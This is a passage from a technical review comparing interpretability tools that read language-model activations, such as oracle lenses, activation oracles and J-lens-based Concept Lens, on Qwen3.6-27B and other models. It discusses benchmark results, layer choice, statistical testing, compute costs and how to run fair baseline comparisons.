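and both the oracle and the teacher can only equal it or fall below it. The teacher's 0.483 is the best estimate so far. Even that may be too low, because trying every set of eight phrases from a large dictionary is usually impractical, and faster searches can miss the best set. The ceiling also rises with $K$, so a method that lists twenty phrases could pass 0.483 without being better at choosing them.

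This ceiling limits how well a method can rebuild activations, but not how many questions it can answer correctly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents its user as a child, and the answer is encoded in a single direction that explains 0.2% of the variance. A linear probe that reads only this direction could be right every time, while a list of phrases that explains 48% of the variance could omit the user's age.

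Results from a later open checkpoint, *Oracle Lens (AO)*, also suggest that the two measures can differ widely. Its developers used reinforcement learning with a frozen reconstructor, which raised the variance explained from 0.120 to 0.155. These figures aren't comparable with 0.183, because this reward allowed at most four concepts. According to its card, the checkpoint averages 0.785 over twelve kinds of task on the developers' own benchmark, including 0.89 for unstated intermediate concepts. So a lens that accounts for less than a sixth of the variance can apparently name the expected concept most of the time. The card doesn't give a text-only score for these tasks, and text inversion alone might be enough for some of them, such as recognising a typo.

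### Three methods on one activation

Gong and colleagues compared the open oracle lens with both versions of Concept Lens on the 2,400 fill-in sentences from their benchmark. All three methods read the same layer-44 activation of Qwen3.6-27B, and each could return ten outputs. The main measure counts a success if any output mentions the target concept. A stricter measure requires an output that contains only the concept. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

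| Method | Target mentioned | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 67 (2.79%) | 67 (2.79%) |
| Oracle lens | 52 (2.17%) | 9 (0.38%) |
| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 26 (1.08%) | 26 (1.08%) |

The top two methods differ by only 15 sentences. If both methods succeeded on the same $m$ sentences, the statistic for McNemar's test is

$$z=\frac{67-52}{\sqrt{67+52-2m}}=\frac{15}{\sqrt{119-2m}}$$

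With no overlap, $z$ is about 1.4, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. $z$ passes the usual threshold of 1.96 only if $m$ is at least 31. The published totals don't include $m$, so they don't clearly show a difference between the two methods. The oracle lens's lead over the J-lens version is more reliable, because $26/\sqrt{78-2m}$ is at least 2.9 whatever the overlap.

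The oracle lens comes last by a wide margin on exact matches, mostly because strict matching penalises its descriptive phrases. Even under the main measure, an accurate description fails if it doesn't include the concept's name.

Layer 44 was a bad choice for all three methods. On this model, the first tokens of the target concepts show up mainly around layers 50 to 60, just after layer 44. Both versions of Concept Lens did far better when they could use all 52 layers in the band. Gong and colleagues chose layer 44 because the public implementation reads activations there. The model card lists an oracle for every fourth layer from 20 to 60, so one could be tested at layer 52 or 56.

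Concept Lens also uses the text of the sentence when it proposes candidates, while the oracle lens receives only the activation. The text probably helped Concept Lens, since the text-only method in the previous section found about half the targets on this model.

Despite these problems, the test is enough to reject the oracle lens's score as an upper bound. A method that needs far less preparation did at least as well on the same activation, and for 97% of the sentences, every method failed at a layer where the concepts are hard to read. This result applies to the open oracle lens, but the unreleased one that Anthropic trained for Haiku 4.5 might do better.

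### Bugs that the code doesn't reveal

*What one activation says about a silent bug*, an unreviewed report from August 2026, tests whether an oracle lens can detect the effect of a bug before the subject model mentions it. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B short programs with a bug, without asking it anything. They then passed one activation from the end of the program to the oracle, sampled ten outputs, and had GPT-5.5 judge each one.

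The checkpoint is different from the one in the layer-44 test. It reads layer 60 for Python programs and layer 56 for other languages, and its name doesn't match any version in the model card. According to the card, all reported evaluations used the layer-44 version, which conflicts with this report.

To make failures easier to interpret, the researchers checked three things about Qwen:

- **It doesn't volunteer the bug.** They had Qwen continue each program eleven times. For the items that passed the strict version of this check, no continuation named, explained or fixed the bug, or showed its error message. Famous bugs failed the check, because Qwen pointed them out in 5 to 10 of the 11 continuations.
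- **It can compute the effect.** When they asked only what the program prints, Qwen gave the wrong output that the bug produces at least four times out of five.
- **It can state the problem.** When they asked if anything was wrong, Qwen explained the bug in all four attempts.

They also ran several controls on the oracle. When the oracle was given random noise of the same length as the activation, only 11 of 490 samples contained any digit, and most of the rest were gibberish in several languages. When it was given an activation from another program, its output was empty or off topic. The strictest control used a corrected version of each program with nearly the same text. The table gives the share of samples that stated the bug's consequence for the buggy program, minus the share for the corrected version.

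| Type of program | Programs | Net success |
|---|---|---|
| Python, wrong kind of result | 9 | 17% |
| Python, crash | 1 | 40% |
| Python, wrong value | 7 | 0% |
| Other languages | 8 | 3% |

About 0.5% of samples on the corrected programs were false alarms, or about one out of 240. The net success rate averaged about 9% over all 25 programs with bugs.

The best result came from a program that ships three orders of four items from a stock of ten. It never checks whether the stock has run out, so it prints −2. Nine of the ten samples indicated a negative number. One gave exactly −2, while others gave −3 or −7. For the corrected program, which prints 2, the samples included "should be 2". The result held when the researchers repeated the sampling.

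The logit lens, a token lens, also detected part of this. It listed " Negative" first at the same position, while the J-lens returned nothing useful. The oracle lens added a number, but it was usually wrong.

The successes come from very few programs. In the group with a 17% average, three programs with negative results scored 90%, 60% and 10%, and the other six scored zero. The program that scored 60% is also weaker evidence. Its text contains the quantity −3, although the report says that the test programs contain no negative numbers because the J-lens tends to repeat them. Qwen had also mentioned the program's bug unprompted in two of eleven continuations.

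The one program that crashes does so when it tries to average a list that a filter has left empty. Four of the ten samples referred to the empty list, for example with "Should return 0 for empty", but none mentioned the resulting division by zero.

The oracle lens failed on most of the other programs. One calculates a battery's charge as 104%, because nothing limits the result to 100%. Qwen never mentioned this bug unprompted, but it computed 104 in five of five attempts and explained the problem in four of four. The oracle's samples were about batteries, and some mentioned 100, but none gave a higher value. The lens also scored zero on a program that charges exactly the wrong customers for shipping, and on all seven programs with a wrong value, such as a discount applied twice. No sample for any program explained why the bug occurred. For a Go program that crashes, Qwen predicted the error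 message word for word, but six of the oracle's ten samples were empty and one stated that the program ran successfully.

The report calls these zeros provable failures of the lens, but its checks prove only that Qwen can compute 104 when asked for the output. In the run that the oracle read, nobody had asked, so Qwen may not have computed the value by the end of the program. A linear probe trained on activations from that position could help show whether it had. If the probe distinguished results above 100% from valid ones in new programs, the information was available and the oracle lens missed it.

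The successes also don't show that the oracle lens found privileged information. The researchers selected programs whose output Qwen can work out from the text at least 80% of the time, so a text-only baseline would beat the oracle lens on almost all of them. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen, and could have recovered enough of the stock program to work out for itself that the result was negative. The corrected versions don't rule this out, because correcting a program changes its text.

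If the activation did contain the 104%, the training objective could explain why the oracle lens missed it. Suppose that another phrase about batteries would explain 2% of the variance and a phrase about exceeding 100% would explain 0.2%. With a limited number of phrases, the oracle lens would score higher by describing the battery again. Training a reader on questions about what programs print would reward it for finding the smaller component.

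The oracle lens is therefore a strong baseline for other tools that read activations, especially when the content takes several words to express and accounts for much of the activation. Its approach can provide an upper bound only for methods that use the same phrase vectors and aim to reconstruct the activation. Even for those methods, the teacher's score estimates that bound better than the trained oracle's score does.

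## Running every baseline on the same model

A reader's score depends on the subject model as well as on the reader. The reader can't recover a fact that the model never computes, and two models of similar size can represent the same fact at different depths. When two papers test different readers on different models, the gap between the scores reflects differences between the models as well as the quality of the readers.

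### A small example

Suppose model X represents the target concept on 80% of test items and model Y on 50%. When the model represents the concept, reader A finds it 50% of the time and reader B 70%. Neither reader ever succeeds by guessing.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 40% | 25% |
| Reader B | 56% | 35% |

If the published results are A on model X and B on model Y, A seems to lead by 40% to 35%, although B is better on both models. The score of B on model X splits the gap into two parts:

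$$40-35=\underbrace{(40-56)}_{\text{readers}}+\underbrace{(56-35)}_{\text{models}}=-16+21$$

The easier model adds 21 points, which hides B's 16-point lead. Dividing each score by the share of items the model represents would correct for this, but nobody knows that share for a real model.

In Gong and colleagues' results, the J-lens version of Concept Lens scored 23.1% on Qwen3.6-27B, and the template lens scored 21.9%. On Llama-3.3-70B, Concept Lens scored 46.5%, about twice the template lens's 23.5%. Comparing Concept Lens's score on Qwen with the template lens's score on Llama would make the two methods look about equal.

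### What has to match

The first thing to match is the checkpoint, because a model's name often covers both a base version and an instruction-tuned one. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a website for inspecting a model's J-lens readings during a chat, offers only lenses fitted on the exact checkpoint in use. It hides lenses fitted on base models because they would not be valid for the instruction-tuned versions. Readers that contain a language model don't transfer freely either, as the Ministral trained on Llama's activations showed. An auditor with an unfamiliar fine-tuned model will usually have to use readers built for the original model, but the comparison is still fair if all the readers were built for the same original.

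The same checkpoint can also produce different activations. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp found this when they ran Qwen3.6-27B with a newer version of the code that computes attention. On an input of 171 tokens, the activations at their chosen layer had a cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of only 0.87 to 0.97 with those from the reference version. The model still generated the same text, so the problem couldn't be detected from its output. Extracting the activations once and giving the same saved files to every reader is safest.

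Layer numbers can be off by one because some code numbers an activation by the block it enters and other code by the block it leaves. The comparison of Concept Lens with the oracle lens used one shared activation, which was "layer 44" in one numbering and the input to block 45 in the other.

A fair comparison also has to account for how many token positions each method reads. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the whole sequence on Taboo. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp used the last ten positions, and a lens reads one position at a time. A fair test could restrict the oracle to one activation, or run the lens at all ten positions and count each additional list of tokens it produces as another attempt.

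The items have to match in wording as well as content. In the plain-question version of Gong and colleagues' fill-in sentences, the target reached the top ten for 56.3% of items on Gemma-3-12B and 30.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. With a prompt to identify the answer from a description, the figures were 43.0% and 43.1%. Even the same list of concepts can differ in difficulty between models, because their tokenizers split words differently. Gemma's tokenizer splits 81% of the benchmark's concepts into exactly two tokens, and Llama's splits 72%.

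The number of outputs affects the score too. A lens that returns ten entries at each of 52 layers has up to 520 chances to include the target, while a phrase lens that reads one layer and returns ten phrases has ten.

Finally, every method needs the same answer format and the same grader. The activation oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named the secret word in 23% of samples when it wrote freely, and in 53% when it scored a list of twenty candidates. If a paper compared the 23% with the accuracy of a probe that chooses among twenty words, 30 percentage points of the difference could come from the format alone.

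### Choosing the layer

The layer can make the largest difference of all these conditions. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp report that their oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was right 6% of the time with activations from half depth (layer 32 of 64) and 41% with activations from three-quarters depth (layer 48). Guessing among the twenty words gives 5%, so a researcher who had tried only half depth would have concluded that the oracle didn't work. Half depth was a natural choice because Karvonen and colleagues had used it for their evaluations.

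No fixed depth works for every model. When Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp tested the oracles at every layer, accuracy peaked at layer 51 of 64 on Qwen3.6-27B but at layer 13 of 42 on Gemma-2-9B. On Gemma, accuracy declined in the second half of the model. Reading both models at the same relative depth would favour one of them.

The 41% is somewhat uncertain. The same oracle scored 35% at layer 48 in the layer-by-layer test, and 23% on the full set of 6,000 samples. The paper doesn't explain the differences, but the layer-by-layer test used five prompts for the subject model instead of a hundred, and those five may have been unusually easy.

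Selecting the best layer on the test items also inflates the score. Suppose that several layers all have a true accuracy of 35% and that the researcher estimates each one from 100 independent samples. The standard error of each estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times 0.65}{100}}=4.8\text{ points}$$

The highest of three such estimates is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, or about 4 points. The highest of twenty is 1.87 standard errors too high, or about 9 points. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors, which reduces the bias, but samples that share a secret word tend to succeed or fail together, which makes each estimate noisier and increases the bias.

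Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp chose the layer for three of their four oracles from three options, using the same twenty secret words as in the main test. This selection can't explain a gap as large as 35 points, so layer 48 was probably the right choice. But the oracle would have a small unfair advantage over another reader with a layer fixed in advance.

The separate data should consist of different secret words, because new samples of the same words aren't independent enough. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers tried to correct the oracle's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer. When they fitted the correction on a random half of the samples, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the other half was 1.8 points. When they fitted it on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the gap was 12.8 points. They did use separate words to choose the sampling temperature,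 tuning it on one, five or ten words and testing it on the rest, with 200 random choices of words. The same procedure would work for choosing the layer.

Gong and colleagues chose a band of layers for each model without using labels. They based the choice on properties of the J-lens on ordinary text, such as how long its top token stays the same across consecutive positions. This gave layers 8 to 59 for Qwen3.6-27B and layers 34 to 75 of 80 for Llama-3.3-70B. Bands chosen this way can't overfit to the answers, but they favour readers that cover many layers.

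A researcher can also test each tool at its own best layer, as long as they choose that layer using items outside the test set. This measures what an auditor could achieve with each tool. Testing every tool at the same layer measures how much each one extracts from the same vector. The tools may rank differently in the two comparisons, so both are worth reporting.

### Which readers exist for which models

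Running every baseline on the same model is hard in practice because few models have more than two or three kinds of reader. Karvonen and colleagues released activation oracles for three open models. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp trained one for Qwen3.6-27B and tested one that other developers had made for Gemma-3-27B. The release page *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has matched J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models but a template lens only for Qwen3.6-27B. The public oracle lenses in *Oracle Lens* are also all for Qwen3.6-27B.

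The table combines releases as of August 2026 with the studies described so far. "Released" means the trained reader is public, and "study" means researchers used one in a published experiment. A dash means only that these sources don't mention one.

| Subject model | Activation oracle | J-lens and R-lens | Template lens | Oracle lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Released | Released | Released | Released | – |
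| Gemma-3-27B | Released | Released | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Released | Study | Study | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Study | Released | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Study | Study | Study | – | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | Study | Study | – | Study |
| Qwen3-14B | – | Study | Study | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Released | – | – | – | Study |
| Gemma-2-9B | Released | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Study | – | – | – | Study |
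| Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | – | Released | – | – | – |

Qwen3.6-27B has every reader in the table except possibly an NLA, far more than any other model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released NLAs for popular open models along with their training code, so a researcher who needs an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B could check whether they released one and, if not, train it. Each NLA reads a single layer, which may not be the layer the other readers use.

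The readers for Qwen3.6-27B also have a layer in common, layer 48. The activation oracle was trained on layers 16, 32 and 48, and the token lenses and the template lens cover layer 48 too. The recommended oracle lens reads only layer 44, but another version reads every fourth layer from 20 to 60. Layer 48 is therefore the obvious place to compare them all, after checking that the releases number their layers in the same way. Like layer 44, it may be slightly early for Concept Lens.

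Anthropic has trained both an oracle lens and an NLA for Haiku 4.5, so its researchers could compare the two directly. Outside researchers can't, because the model is closed and, as Gong and colleagues note, its oracle lens is not public. The most impressive examples of the oracle lens come from this model, on which outsiders can't test any other tool for reading activations.

Two readers with the same name can differ, even for the same model. The J-lenses on the release page were fitted on 25 prompts each. Gong and colleagues used 100 for their R-lens for Qwen3.6-27B, and the lenses on *Jacobian Lens Playground* were fitted on 1,000. A researcher who compared a J-lens and an R-lens from different sources could mistake a difference in fitting data for a difference between the methods. The matched pairs avoid this problem, but for two of the eight models the developers tried several versions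 of the R-lens and released the one that read best. They didn't select the J-lenses this way.

### What it costs to add a model

If no reader exists for a model, someone has to build one. Gong and colleagues measured the compute this takes for Qwen3.6-27B in A100-hours, assuming a J-lens is already available. An A100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip.

| Reader | Layers | A100-hours | API fees | Storage | Typical time per prompt |
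|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens | 52 | 0.05–0.1 | None | 5 GiB | 4.4 s |
| Template lens | 52 | 20–30 | $1,500–2,000 | 43 GiB | 0.56 s |
| Oracle lens | 1 | 2,000–4,000 (estimate) | None | 169 GiB | 5.1 s |

Researchers presenting a competing method extrapolated the figure for the oracle lens from trial runs of the public training code. They say that each additional layer needs its own components. However, one version reads eleven layers with a single oracle, which suggests that layers can share part of the training, so multiplying the estimate by the number of layers would probably give too high a total. Even so, the lowest estimate is more than sixty times the highest figure for the template lens.

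The template lens takes longer to prepare than Concept Lens but is faster to use. If both ran on one A100 at the speeds in the table, the template lens would make up its extra preparation time after roughly 19,000 to 28,000 prompts, not counting the API fees.

An activation oracle takes less compute to train than an oracle lens. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp trained theirs for Qwen3.6-27B in about 36 hours on one B200, a newer and faster chip than the A100. Training the twenty secret-word models for their test took about as long, at about two hours each on the same chip. Sharing the test models can therefore save as much compute as sharing the oracle.

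Adapting the code to a new model takes work that GPU-hours don't measure. In Qwen3.6-27B, three-quarters of the layers that move information between tokens have an unusual design, and the original training code for activation oracles didn't recognise their parts. It attached the oracle's adapter to only the other quarter, and the training loss stayed too high. The code also collected some activations from positions that were off by one token. A researcher who needed the oracle only as a baseline might have missed both problems and reported that activation oracles perform badly on this model.

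These compute requirements largely determine which baselines a paper includes. Gong and colleagues say that all of their experiments can be reproduced in about 500 A100-hours. They estimate that training an oracle lens for one layer of a second model would have taken at least four times as much compute. So they built the template lens for all five of their models, but compared Concept Lens with the oracle lens only where a public oracle lens existed, at a layer that suited neither method.

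Researchers can also save compute by copying a competing tool's score from an earlier paper, as Karvonen and colleagues did for the secret-keeping tasks. The model is then the same, but the guesser, the prompts or the set of secret words may differ. Saving compute is a poor reason to leave out the floor baselines, because a constant guess needs no GPU and a text-only baseline needs only an ordinary language model.

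### Comparing the readers item by item

Running two readers on the same model and items also makes the comparison more precise. Some items are hard for every reader. If both readers face the same hard items, the difficulty largely cancels out when one subtracts their scores. For accuracies $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$,

$$\text{Var}(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)=\text{Var}(\hat p_A)+\text{Var}(\hat p_B)-2\,\text{Cov}(\hat p_A,\hat p_B)$$

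With separate items the covariance is zero. With shared items it is usually positive, which reduces the variance of the difference.

The following results are invented. Two readers try to name the secret words of six models, with the same prompts for both.

| Secret word | Reader A | Reader B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gold" | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| "moon" | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| "book" | 30% | 24% | 6 |
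| "ship" | 50% | 35% | 15 |
| "leaf" | 20% | 22% | −2 |
| "song" | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Average | 45% | 38% | 7 |

Reader A's scores range from 10% to 90%, and reader B's vary almost as much. If the two columns came from unrelated sets of words, the standard error of the 7-point difference would be 17 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The paired differences range only from −2 to 15. Their standard deviation is 5.7, so the standard error is $5.7/\sqrt{6}=2.3$ points.

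A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the words:

1. Draw six words at random from the table, with replacement, and keep both readers' scores for each. One draw might be "gold", "gold", "ship", "leaf", "song" and "moon".
2. Average the differences. For this draw they are 10, 10, 15, −2, 5 and 8, which average 7.7.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

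For this table, the paired bootstrap gives a range of about 3 to 11 points, so reader A is probably better. An unpaired bootstrap, which draws the words for each reader separately, gives a range about 60 points wide, with zero well inside it. With only six words, the paired range is somewhat too narrow. A standard t-interval on the same six differences runs from 1.1 to 12.9 points.

As with the donor matrix, the resampling should draw whole words rather than individual samples. When Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp compared ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, they also ran a stricter version that resampled the words, the subject model's prompts and the wordings of the question at the same time. In 98.1% of these resamples on Qwen3.6-27B, scoring the candidate words separated right answers from wrong ones better than the probability of the written answer did.

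Sharing the word list but not the model gives much less of this benefit, because a word's difficulty depends heavily on the model and the oracle. In the same study, the oracle for Qwen3-8B named "ship" in 58% of samples and "blue" in 18%, while the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named "ship" in 10% and "blue" in 50%. Across all twenty words, the correlation between the two oracles' accuracies is only about 0.36.

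### What a second model adds

A comparison on one model shows only which reader is better on that model, and Qwen3.6-27B may be an unusual model to rely on. It was the worst of the five models for the J-lens version of Concept Lens, and the only one on which proposing concepts without a lens worked better. But testing each reader on a different model doesn't show which reader is better on any model.

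A better answer is to repeat the full comparison on a second model and calculate the difference between the readers within each model. As an example, the table uses Gong and colleagues' results to show how far one method leads another, in percentage points, on the share of targets in the top ten.

| Subject model | Concept Lens (J-lens) over template lens | R-lens over J-lens version of Concept Lens |
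|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4 | 17.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.5 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.2 | 17.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.0 | 15.3 |

The R-lens improved Concept Lens by at least 15 points on every model, so testing any one of them would have given a reasonable idea of the gain. The lead over the template lens ranged from 1.2 to 24.4 points. The two methods would have looked nearly equal in a study of Qwen3.6-27B alone, but in a study of Llama-3.1-8B alone, one would have looked more than twice as good as the other. Testing both models would at least have shown that the size of the lead depends on the model.

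The second model should come from a different family, since Qwen3.5-27B may share many of the peculiarities of Qwen3.6-27B. Gemma-3-27B is the best candidate because it already has an activation oracle, a J-lens and an R-lens. Calibrating Concept Lens for it should take little compute, and a template lens would probably take about as much as it did for Qwen. The oracle lens would be missing unless someone trained one for Gemma. Without it, the results on Gemma could show whether the ranking of the other readers holds, but the evidence for the oracle lens's place in that ranking would still come only from Qwen3.6-27B.
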